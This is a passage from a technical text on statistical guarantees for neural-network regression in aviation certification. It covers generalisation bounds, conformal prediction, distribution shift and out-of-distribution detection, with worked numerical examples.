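For cameras, it is better to measure disturbances in physical terms. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) calls a system robust if its position error stays below a threshold for every geometric change within set limits. Smoothing can also use physical disturbances. If the noise is one random brightness offset for the whole image, the percentile theorem limits how far the median moves when the brightness changes, and ε can be large because only one number varies. However, the system must create the disturbed copies from the image it has, and it cannot reliably generate the view from a camera one metre to the left.

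## What a finite sample can guarantee

A statistical guarantee does not require a limit on how fast the true function can change, but it is weaker than a proof that covers every input. If the measured inputs are a random sample of those that occur in service, the errors on the sample can be used to bound the mean error in service.

### Bounds from a held-out test set

A loss is a number that scores the error on one input, such as the absolute error. Suppose it always lies between 0 and B, and an engineer runs a finished network on n independent random inputs from the distribution in service. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test inputs,

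mean loss in service ≤ mean loss on the test inputs + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 10,000 inputs and 99 percent confidence (δ = 0.01), the margin is B·√(4.605/20,000), or about 0.015B. If an estimate of remaining life can be wrong by at most 1,000 hours, the margin is about 15 hours. If the mean error in the test is 40 hours, the mean error in service is then at most about 55 hours, at the same confidence.

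The bound does not depend on the network's size, so it is equally tight for a network with ten weights or ten billion. The margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and reaching 0.001B would take 2.3 million test inputs. The bound holds only if nobody used the test inputs to train or choose the network. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) gives a version for an engineer who picks one of M networks by their results on the same sample. It replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), so choosing the best of 100 networks raises the margin from 0.015B to 0.021B.

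Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of losses between 0 and B, which makes it loose when most errors are small. For the helicopter weight estimator, the mean test error was 1.9 percent of the maximum take-off weight. Because the network clips its output, no error can exceed 50 percent if the empty weight is half the maximum and the helicopter is not overloaded. With 2,110 test samples, Hoeffding's inequality then limits the mean error in service to 3.6 percent. Valot and colleagues obtained 2.0 percent by resampling, which is only approximate for a finite sample. An empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the measured variance, is rigorous and would give about 2.3 percent if the errors had a standard deviation of 2 percent.

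Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound when failures are rare. Suppose the loss is 1 when the error exceeds a tolerance and 0 otherwise, and none of 10,000 test inputs fails. At 95 percent confidence, the inequality bounds the failure probability at 1.2 percent, whereas the 3/n rule bounds it at 0.03 percent.

### Errors without a maximum

The error of a regression network often has no maximum, unlike the loss of a classifier, which is either right or wrong. Without a maximum, a test sample alone cannot bound the mean error. Suppose a network is wrong by a million hours on one input in 100,000. Those inputs add 10 hours to the mean error, but a test on 10,000 random inputs will include none of them about nine times in ten. A larger error on the same inputs would raise the mean further, without limit, and the test would be just as likely to miss it.

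An engineer can restore the bound by clipping the output, provided the true value also has known limits. Counting the errors above a tolerance also works, but it bounds only how often large errors occur, not how large they are. The remaining option is to assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a normal distribution. This is the riskiest option, because a sample contains few of the extreme errors that would contradict the assumption.

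### Bounds from the training data

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the training error, because training chose the network to fit the same examples used to measure that error. One remedy is to treat training as a choice among all M networks that the architecture can represent and to use ln(M/δ) again. The Airbus stress model has about 77,000 weights and biases at 32 bits each, so M is about 2^2,464,000. With 50,000 training examples, the margin would be 4.1B. The loss can't exceed B anyway, so the bound is vacuous (true but uninformative). A margin of 0.1B would require 85 million examples.

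VC bounds replace the number of networks with a measure of their flexibility. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way, and the pseudodimension is the equivalent for regression. For ReLU networks, both typically grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, so the replacement improves the bound little for large networks. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that such bounds are often vacuous for modern networks. They are so large because they must hold for every network with the given architecture. A large architecture includes networks that fit all the training examples and are wrong almost everywhere else, so the bound can't be small.

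PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by favouring some networks in advance. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the engineer gives each possible network f a prior probability P(f). In the simplest version, the margin for the network that training finally picks is

B·√((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that such a bound depends on the chosen network only through its prior probability and its performance on the data, so the bound holds for any training method. A common prior favours networks with short descriptions. If a compression program fixed in advance can store the network in k bits, P(f) can be set to 2^(−k), which makes ln(1/P(f)) about 0.69k. The table gives the resulting margins for 50,000 training examples and 99 percent confidence.

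| Stored size of the network | Margin |
|---|---|
| 308,000 bytes (Airbus stress model, uncompressed) | 4.1B |
| 10,000 bytes | 0.74B |
| 1,000 bytes | 0.24B |
| 100 bytes | 0.075B |

A useful bound therefore requires extreme compression. Starting from a pre-trained network helps because that network is fixed before the new data arrive, so only the changes to it need to be stored.

Compression can also change which network the bound covers. If storing the network in fewer bits alters its outputs, the bound applies to the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original. The general form of PAC-Bayes has a similar limitation. It replaces ln(1/P(f)) with a measure of how much a distribution Q over networks differs from the prior, and it bounds the average loss of networks drawn at random from Q. An engineer who deploys one fixed network needs a further argument to bound that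 network's loss.

### The strongest recent results

Several recent papers certify the network as trained, which is the stated aim of *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) reports some of the tightest bounds so far for image classifiers trained from scratch. Its method measures the quality of the representation the network has learned instead of counting weights. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, it proves an error rate of at most 13.0 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 17.36 percent in other work from 2026. For a simple feed-forward network on handwritten digits, the bound is 4.8 percent.

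The same method gives an error limit above 95 percent for feed-forward networks on CIFAR, although their test error is 44 percent. Its limit is also vacuous for a vision transformer on the harder CIFAR-100. Even when the method gives a useful limit, an ordinary test on held-out data gives a tighter one. For example, if a classifier mislabels 5 percent of 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality limits its error rate to 6.5 percent with 99 percent confidence.

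For language models, *Requential Coding* (2026) obtains bounds from a compression method that uses self-generated training data. Among models of different sizes that each trained once on the same two billion tokens (words or word fragments), both the bounds and the measured test loss improve with model size. Earlier compression methods gave competitive bounds only for small models trained for a long time.

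All these results concern classification or text. A language model's usual loss has no maximum either, since the model can give the correct next word a probability close to zero. Researchers cap the loss by mixing the model's prediction with a small uniform probability for every word. In regression, clipping caps the loss, and the bound then applies to the clipped network.

### What EASA and Daedalean did with these bounds

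EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops flight control software, studied these questions together. In their 2020 study, they examined how networks generalise, using landing guidance as the example. In their 2021 study, which Cima and colleagues describe, they used aircraft detection and examined how to preserve performance guarantees when a model is moved from the training computer to the aircraft.

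Later in 2021, Daedalean worked out a bound for a regression network in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). They first summarize the theory from the 2020 study. VC-type bounds are usually vacuous for deep networks, and newer bounds were still weak. One from 2019 guaranteed only that accuracy on ImageNet was above 5 percent, for a network that reached 65 percent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend using test data to get the performance figure and complexity-based bounds to check for overfitting, though they do only the first in this report.

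The system estimates six numbers from a camera image of a runway, such as the position of the vanishing point, and predicts a standard deviation for each. Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by its predicted standard deviation and treat the result as normally distributed, with a true standard deviation σ below 5. The mean of this normalised error then lies within

√2·σ·erf⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n

of the mean in the test, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. For a million images and a total failure probability of one in ten million, the margin is 0.029. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, the mean lies between 0.255 and 0.313 and the standard deviation between 0.37 and 0.739.

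The million test images are hypothetical. Balduzzi and colleagues took their averages from a smaller validation set and assumed that a million images would give the same values. They estimate that collecting the images would take 46 hours of flight at six frames per second, and that 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.

The assumption that errors are normally distributed is critical for safety. Under that assumption, with the largest mean and standard deviation in these intervals, the error exceeds three predicted standard deviations in about one image in 7,000. Without it, the same mean and standard deviation guarantee only that this happens in at most 7 percent of images. The measured errors looked roughly normal overall, but they deviated mostly at the extremes, and those are the errors that matter for safety.

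The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. On approaches in the training data, errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames at six frames per second. A million frames then give about as much information about the mean as 56,000 independent ones, and the margin grows from 0.029 to about 0.12. Errors can also be correlated across all the images of a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. For an aircraft that lands at new airports, the number of runways in the test may matter more than the number of images.

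EASA still asks for such bounds in its concept paper, and one task in its later research project on approving machine learning was titled "Generalization guarantee". Later projects have used other methods: resampling for the helicopter and an exhaustive comparison for the safety nets.

### How many samples uniform accuracy needs

All these bounds limit a mean, so they can't exclude a rare, large error like the spike in the altered squaring network. Knowing more about the true function could help, but Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) prove in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* that knowing it is a ReLU network of a given size is not enough.

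They consider all ReLU networks with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers (at least three), up to 3d units per layer, and weights and biases of at most c in absolute value. Suppose an algorithm can observe the exact output of any such network at m points and then reproduce it everywhere to within ε. Then

m ≥ (Ω/(32·d·ε))^d, where Ω = c^L·(3d)^(L−1)/48

The bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. It holds for every algorithm, regardless of computing time, even one that chooses each point after seeing the earlier outputs. By contrast, the number of samples needed for a small root-mean-square error grows only polynomially with d.

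The proof uses a spike that the samples miss. Splitting each of the d input dimensions into k intervals gives k^d boxes, so with fewer than k^d samples, at least one box is empty. A small ReLU network can output zero everywhere except for a spike inside that box. The algorithm receives only zeros, so it can't distinguish this network from one that always outputs zero, and it must be wrong by at least half the spike's height for one of the two. Choosing the sample points at random doesn't help, because enough boxes stay empty.

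The number of samples this requires depends on how steep the spike can be, and therefore on the limits on the weights. Berner and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough. The table applies both theorems to networks with 15 inputs and seven layers of up to 45 units. In its last two rows, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer, and to the same quantity for the biases.

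| Limit on the weights | Tolerance ε | Samples needed, at least | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight at most 2 | 1/1,024 | 10^160 | 10^243 |
| Root of summed squares at most 2 | 1/1,024 | 7 × 10^15 | 10^86 |
| Root of summed squares at most 2 | 0.01 | 5 | 10^70 |

The number of samples in the first row exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe, about 10^80. The last row, with tighter limits on the weights and a looser tolerance, shows that the theorem can also be almost uninformative, since it places the number of samples needed somewhere between five and 10^70. Berner and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suspect that neither bound is optimal.

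The theorem is also a worst-case result: it proves that each algorithm fails on at least one network in the class, but that network may not be typical. The class in the first row includes functions far steeper than most that engineers encounter. Knowing more about the function can make exact recovery possible. For example, m samples determine a polynomial in one variable exactly if its degree is known to be below m. The theorem also doesn't limit verification, because a verifier uses the network's weights and a known reference function instead of inferring them from samples.

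Experiments suggest that the gap between mean and uniform error occurs in practice, though it is much smaller than the worst case. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as large. They then trained 8,640 networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with one or three inputs. With one input, the largest error seemed to stop shrinking as the number of samples grew. In one example, this happened because the imitated network had narrow spikes between the samples.

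### Using verified regions to tighten a bound

A verifier can cover the space between samples, so it is natural to combine the two kinds of evidence. Walker and Lomuscio propose to do this for classifiers. Suppose a verifier has proved that the loss is zero throughout a region, and an input in service falls in that region with probability p. Then

mean loss in service = (1 − p) × mean loss outside the region

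Only the second factor needs a statistical bound. Suppose p is 0.9 and 1,000 of 10,000 test inputs fall outside the region. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.048B for those 1,000 inputs at 99 percent confidence, and multiplying by 1 − p = 0.1 reduces it to 0.0048B. Without the verifier, the same inequality applied to all 10,000 inputs gives a margin of 0.015B.

Walker and Lomuscio's own formula for the margin is too optimistic, because its proof mishandles the random number of samples that fall outside the region. Suppose half of all inputs are in the region and the loss is always 1 elsewhere. With 10,000 samples, their formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.00001, but it is actually about 0.000046. The calculation above avoids this error by treating the outside inputs as a separate sample.

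In practice nobody knows p exactly. Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating a lower limit for it from another sample and adding the two failure probabilities. If the region depends only on the inputs, this sample needs no true values, so data from ordinary flights would do, even if nobody weighed the helicopter.

For regression, the verifier would have to prove that the error in the region is below some limit e, and the bound would then be p·e plus the contribution from outside the region. This proof requires a reference function, which does not exist for the helicopter or the bearing. The region must also be large enough to contain a useful share of the inputs. Small neighbourhoods of chosen points, such as those in the Airbus study, probably contain almost none of the load combinations that a new flight would produce. Walker and Lomuscio report no experiments that would show what value of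 p is achievable.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) applies interval propagation, a method used by verifiers, to the stability of the loss, meaning how much the loss on an input can change when the training data change slightly. The inputs with the worst stability usually lie far from any data, so averaging over observed inputs gives tighter bounds than assuming the worst case everywhere. Its tests include MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, as bounds from interval propagation usually do.

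### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches an interval to each output instead of bounding a mean. In its basic form for regression, it has four steps:

1. Train the network, then collect n new examples with known true values, called the calibration set.
2. Calculate the residual |y − f(x)| for each of them and sort the residuals by size.
3. For a coverage of 90 percent, let q be the k-th smallest residual, where k is 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up.
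4. For a new input x, output the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration points, k is 90. If the 90th smallest residual is 60 hours and the network predicts 500 hours for a new bearing, the interval runs from 440 to 560 hours.

If the new bearing's residual and the 99 others come independently from the same distribution and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most q exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90 percent. This proof uses only ranks, so the residuals need no maximum and no particular distribution. The network can be of any size or accuracy, though an inaccurate one gives wide intervals.

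The interval's width can also vary with the input. If a second model U(x) predicts the size of the error, the engineer sorts |y − f(x)| − U(x) instead and outputs f(x) ± (U(x) + q). The coverage guarantee is the same however poor the second model is, but a good one makes the intervals narrow where the network is accurate.

### Coverage on average and at each input

The 90 percent coverage is an average over inputs. For the squaring network with evenly spread inputs and a very large calibration set, q is about 0.0619. The interval f(x) ± 0.0619 then contains x² at every input except those within 0.025 of 0.25 or 0.75, where it misses by at most 0.0006. Adding the spike would barely change q, but at its tip the interval would miss the true value by 1. Similarly, if a tenth of bearings are about to fail, intervals with 90 percent coverage could miss for every one of them.

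Ideally, an interval would have 90 percent coverage at each input separately. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014 that any method that guarantees this for every possible distribution must produce intervals with infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero on its own. When inputs follow a continuous distribution, every input has probability zero, so such a method is not useful.

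The reason is similar to the one for the hidden spike. Around any such input there is a neighbourhood so small that the data almost certainly contain no point from it. If the true values there were different, for example spread over a range of a million hours, the data would be the same and the method would return the same interval. That interval would have to cover 90 percent of the true values in both cases. Since the range could be any size, no finite interval is long enough.

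An engineer can get a guarantee for groups of inputs by dividing the inputs into regions, such as parts of an aircraft's surface, and calibrating each region separately. This gives 90 percent coverage on average within each region, but leaves fewer calibration points for each.

### Small calibration sets

The 90 percent is also an average over calibration sets, whereas an engineer usually has only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, study this problem for surrogate models in engineering, where each calibration point may require an expensive simulation. If the interval uses the k-th smallest of n residuals, its true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. For n = 99 and k = 90, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is

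√(90·10/(100²·101)) ≈ 0.03

About 6 percent of calibration sets of this size give true coverage below 85 percent. For 100 points, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that about 46 percent of sets give less than 90 percent coverage and about 10 percent give less than 86 percent. With ten separate regions of 100 points each, the chance that at least one falls below 86 percent is therefore about 65 percent.

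Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose choosing k, the rank of the calibration residual that sets the interval width, so that coverage reaches a stated minimum with a stated confidence. With 99 calibration points, using the 95th smallest residual instead of the 90th gives at least 90 percent coverage with 97 percent confidence. Using the 94th would lower the confidence to slightly less than 94 percent. Moving from the 90th to the 95th widens the intervals by about a fifth if the errors are normally distributed. For large calibration sets, the new rule and the standard one give nearly the same intervals. The paper checks the coverage distribution in 10,000 simulated repetitions with artificial errors, which confirms the mathematics but does not show that real engineering data meet its assumptions.

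High coverage needs far more data because the rank k cannot exceed n. Average coverage of 99 percent takes at least 99 calibration points, and 99.999 percent takes at least 99,999. To reach 99.999 percent with 95 percent confidence from a single calibration set, an engineer needs about 300,000 points and must use the largest residual as q. The 3/n rule gives the same number of points.

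## Inputs outside the training distribution

A conformal interval keeps its coverage only if the inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and bounds on the mean error depend on the same condition. This condition rarely holds exactly, because products stay in use for years while weather, customers and machines change.

### Four cases that people confuse

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs in service. People use these terms for four situations that could arise with the helicopter weight estimator.

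| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Rare input inside the operational design domain | A permitted take-off in extreme cold, which the training flights almost never include |
| Input outside the domain | A take-off above the maximum approved altitude |
| New mix of familiar inputs | Mountain take-offs rise from 5 to 60 percent of flights |
| Changed relation between input and truth | New rotor blades lift more at the same power, so the same flight parameters now go with a higher weight |

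Statisticians call a new mix of familiar inputs "covariate shift" and a changed relation between inputs and output "concept shift". Concept shift is the hardest to notice because the inputs can look exactly as before, so checking them alone cannot reveal it. The operator would have to weigh some helicopters and compare the measured weights with the estimates.

### What each guarantee still covers

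| Guarantee | Rare input inside the domain | Input outside the domain | New mix | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified limits or stability over a box of inputs | Holds | Holds if the box includes it | Holds | Holds |
| Verified error bound against a reference function | Holds | Holds if the box includes it | Holds | Fails if the old reference function is now wrong |
| Bound on the mean error | Covers it only as part of the average | No cover | Can fail | Can fail |
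| Prediction interval | Covers it only as part of the average | No cover | Can fail | Can fail |

Verified bounds hold for every point in the box, whatever the distribution, because they concern only the network. For the same reason, they don't show that the output is correct. Interval propagation proves in one step that the squaring network's output stays between 0 and 4 for every input from 0 to 3. At x = 3 the network returns 4, but the correct value is 9.

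A bound on the mean error only weakly limits the error on a small group of inputs. If the mean error is at most m, the mean over a group that makes up a fraction q of the inputs can be as high as m/q. In the earlier example, the mean error in estimates of bearing life was at most 55 hours. A type that makes up one bearing in a hundred could then have a mean error of 1,000 hours, the largest possible in that example.

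By the same arithmetic, if mountain take-offs become 12 times as common, as in the table above, a mean error of 2 percent of the maximum weight could rise to 24 percent in the worst case, even though none of the take-offs is of a new kind. The new mix would not change a bound on the uniform error.

### Why ReLU networks become linear far from the data

A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. As an input moves away from the data in a straight line, it eventually reaches a last piece, and from there the output changes at a constant rate. The squaring network's last kink is at 0.5, and above it the slope is 1.5.

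| x | Network | x² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 100 | 85.5 |

This argument doesn't show how far away the last piece begins, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that for trained networks it usually begins close to the data. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of many networks outside the training range, and the lines always explained more than 99 percent of the variation. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the slope along any direction from the origin comes within ε of a constant at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, but the experiments covered ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

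In those experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions when the training data covered every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input had been constant during training, or when some inputs had always had the same sign. So even a linear relation between altitude and weight does not guarantee correct extrapolation if every training flight took off at sea level.

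Other activation functions change the pattern but don't remove the problem. Networks with tanh units extrapolated tanh well and other functions badly. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that the error grew without limit on both sides of the data. More data from the same range doesn't help. When they trained a network of 12 ReLUs on a parabola, going from 5 to 150 training points reduced the error within the range from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the kinks ended up in better places, but the network was still a straight line beyond the outermost kink.

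Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes the same rule as the process behind the data. This is true if the answers must be exact, but a model that computes a different rule can still stay within an engineer's tolerance. The squaring network doesn't compute x², yet its error stays below 0.0625, its largest error on [0, 1], up to x = 1.10. How far such a margin extends depends on how sharply the true function bends, which can't be determined from the training data.

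### Carrying a mean error over to new conditions

The standard theory of distribution shift bounds the error in new conditions by the error in old ones plus two further terms. Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known version, for classifiers, in 2010. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh had given a version that covers regression in 2009. For the mean absolute error of a network f from some class of networks, it has the form

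error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + D + λ

D measures how much the two input distributions differ, relative to this class of networks. Any two networks in the class have a mean gap between their outputs under the old conditions and another under the new conditions. D is the largest difference between these two means over all pairs of networks. λ is the smallest sum of the errors under the old and new conditions that a single network in the class can achieve.

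The proof takes three steps. Let h be the network that achieves λ.

1. In the new conditions, the error of f is at most the error of h plus the mean gap between f and h.
2. That gap is at most D larger than it is in the old conditions.
3. In the old conditions, the gap is at most the error of f plus the error of h.

The two errors of h add up to λ, which gives the bound.

An engineer can estimate D without any true values, because D only compares networks with one another. But D may be useless for a flexible class of networks. Suppose the old inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the new ones between 1 and 2. The squaring network f(x) and the network f(x) + K·ReLU(x − 1) agree on all the old inputs but differ by K/2 on average on the new ones. If the weights are unbounded, K can be arbitrarily large, so D is infinite.

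The term λ is a deeper problem because estimating it requires true values from the new conditions. If the true function is x² up to 1, it could continue as x² or as x² + 1,000·(x − 1). Labelled data from [0, 1] and unlabelled inputs from [1, 2] are identical in both cases, so they can't show which is right or how large λ is. Someone who has true values from the new conditions can test the network on them directly, and with 1,000 independent examples Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.05 times the largest possible error.

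### A recent bound that does not hold

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, offer a bound without the unknown term. They assume that the relation between input and truth stays the same and that the input distribution moves by at most ρ. This is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound is

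loss in new conditions ≤ loss in old conditions + ρ·K·L

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and K limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. Everything on the right could be computed or estimated, so the bound would be very useful if it were true.

The bound is false. A network with constant output has L = 0, so the bound implies that its loss never grows when the inputs move. But a network that always outputs 0 approximates x² with a mean error of 1/3 on [0, 1] and an error of 9 at x = 3. The squaring network also violates the bound. Its mean absolute error is 0.04 for inputs spread evenly over [0, 1]. Moving all of them to x = 3 gives ρ = 2.5, and with K = 1 and L = 1.5 the bound is about 3.8, but the actual error is 5. Gokavarapu and colleagues require losses between 0 and 1. Dividing the error by 5 meets this condition, but the actual loss is then 1, which still exceeds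 the bound of 0.76.

The mistake is in the proof that the expected loss changes slowly from one input to the next. The proof lets the prediction change between the two inputs but keeps the true value fixed. A correct version for the absolute error replaces L with L plus the true function's maximum rate of change. For x² on [0, 3] that rate is 6, and the bound becomes 18.8, which is valid but nearly four times too high. Like the error bounds from measurements discussed earlier, this bound requires a limit on the true function's rate of change, which has to come from physics.

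### Prediction intervals under shift

The squaring network's conformal interval also fails badly on [1, 2]. The interval f(x) ± 0.0619 has 90 percent coverage on [0, 1], but on [1, 2] it contains the true value only for x up to about 1.10. Its coverage therefore drops to about 10 percent for inputs spread evenly over [1, 2].

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore coverage when the mix of inputs changes. Each calibration example and the new input get a weight w(x), which is how common the input is in service divided by how common it was in the calibration data. The width q is then the smallest residual for which the calibration examples with residuals up to q hold at least 90 percent of the combined weight of all the calibration examples and the new input.

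Suppose an engineer calibrates with 90 bearings from dry places and 9 from the coast, drawn from a population in which one bearing in eleven is coastal. In service, half are coastal, so each coastal bearing has a weight of 5.5 and each dry one 0.55. When the interval is for a new coastal bearing, the total weight, including that bearing's own, is 49.5 + 49.5 + 5.5 = 104.5, and each coastal bearing accounts for 5.3 percent of it. An interval with 90 percent coverage must therefore be wide enough to cover the largest of the nine coastal residuals. For 95 percent coverage the interval is infinite, because the 99 calibration examples make up only 94.7 percent of the total weight.

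This method assumes that the relation between inputs and true outputs has not changed, that the calibration distribution includes every kind of input seen in deployment, and that the weights are correct. In practice, engineers estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs, and errors in these estimates can reduce coverage. Weighting cannot compensate for kinds of input that the calibration distribution never produces.

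Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs none of these assumptions. It adjusts the intervals as the true values arrive. With a target of 10 percent misses and a step size of 0.01, the method lowers its working miss rate by 0.009 after every miss, which widens the next interval, and raises it by 0.001 after every hit. For any sequence of inputs and true values, the share of misses over T predictions differs from 10 percent by at most

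0.91/(0.01·T)

This is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 after 10,000. The proof is that the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss once the working rate falls below zero, and becomes empty and must miss once the rate rises above one. The rate therefore always stays close to the range from 0 to 1, so the adjustments made after hits and misses must nearly cancel in the long run.

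The guarantee is weak for safety, because the intervals widen only after they have missed true values. A method that returned an infinite interval nine times in ten and an empty one otherwise would also satisfy the guarantee. The true values also have to arrive quickly, but a bearing's remaining life is known only when the bearing fails, perhaps after the airline has relied on hundreds of estimates.

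### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If no guarantee covers an input, the system could try to detect this and reject the estimate. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and rejects those above a threshold. It can wrongly accept an input from outside the training distribution or reject one from inside it.

A detector normally learns from familiar inputs only. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues count a method as successful if, with enough data, it gets close to the best detector in its class for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. They prove that this is generally impossible if the two distributions may overlap. For example, a faulty sensor that always reads 0.95 gives the squaring network a perfectly normal input. Whether the detector should reject 0.95 depends on how often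 the fault occurs, which can't be learned from the training data.

Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detectors built on networks of a fixed size cannot succeed for every pair if there are infinitely many possible inputs, because the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be more complicated than the network can represent. These are worst-case results, like the earlier one on learning with small uniform error, and they also give conditions under which detection is learnable. An applicant who claims that a detector works therefore has to state which unfamiliar inputs it should catch.

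Most published figures are for classifiers. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 percent. In the 2023 version of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, the best add-on detectors for a standard ImageNet classifier scored about 78 percent when the unfamiliar photographs resembled the familiar ones, and about 96 percent when they were very different. Newer methods have improved on this. But even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the rest produces about 50 false alarms for every correct alarm.

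Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are harder to evaluate for regression than for classification. A classifier for dog breeds has no right answer for a photograph of a cat, so researchers can test its detector with photographs of other things. For a regression network, an unfamiliar input usually has a correct output, and the network's output may be close to it. The squaring network is accurate at 1.1, outside its training range, while the spiked version is wrong by more than 1 at x = 0.25, well inside that range. A detector that rejected 1.1 and accepted 0.25 would correctly identify the unfamiliar input, but it would reject an accurate output and accept an inaccurate one. A fair test needs true values for unfamiliar inputs, and these are often unavailable.

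Many methods for detecting such inputs in classifiers rely on class probabilities, which regression networks don't have. Common substitutes are the distance to the nearest training data and the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Rocha and colleagues tested both on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. A model that recovered the exact formula could answer 56.3 percent of the distant test questions from the training data alone. The ensembles answered those questions wrongly with high confidence, and the distance-based scores ranked them as the most uncertain. Both kinds of score can therefore mislead, though a test on one artificial function with an exact formula doesn't show how often such failures occur in engineering.

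### Can a detector carry a safety argument?

Suppose one take-off in 1,000 has inputs that the weight estimator can't handle, every undetected case leads to a failure, and the permitted rate is one failure in 100,000 take-offs. The detector may then miss at most 1 percent of these cases. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent cases without a miss would show this with 95 percent confidence.

That is a feasible test, but the 300 cases must be a random sample of the unsuitable inputs that will occur in service. Engineers can collect data from flights with ice on the rotor or a drifting sensor, but they cannot sample problems that nobody has thought of, and the detector could miss up to 100 percent of those. If it missed every unsuitable input in this example, the failure rate would be 100 times the limit. In a safety argument, engineers can therefore rely on a learned detector for named conditions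 with test data. For everything else, they should assume that it misses and use a different safeguard, such as a pilot who compares the estimate with the load sheet.

A rule that compares flight parameters with the approved ranges doesn't have this weakness, because engineers can prove which inputs it accepts. They can also use a detector that accepts an input only if it lies within a set distance of a measured example. The earlier error bound from measurements then provably holds for every accepted input, though the detector may reject some good ones. This again requires a known limit on how fast the true function can change, and enough examples to cover the domain. The weight estimator has 350 inputs, so almost every new take-off would probably be too far from all recorded ones.

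### Proofs over generated shifts

Verification can cover some shifts directly if a generative model can produce them. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained generators that take an image and a few extra numbers and return the same image with more fog, less light or a different slant. The verifier tried to prove that a classifier gives the right label for every version the generator can produce from extra numbers of size at most δ.

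Such generators usually end in sigmoid functions, and a verifier can only enclose a sigmoid's curve between straight lines. Wu and colleagues started with loose bounds. Whenever the verifier found a counterexample that the real network did not produce, they added a tighter bound made of two straight segments at that point and tried again. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they certified.

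| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear (slant) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Small photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Training on generated images helped, and in a separate test on digits it raised the share of images certified at δ = 0.1 from 62.4 to 86.6 percent. Verifiers have also improved since 2022. Ladner and colleagues report that six tools settled all 72 instances of a competition benchmark based on the shear test, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8.

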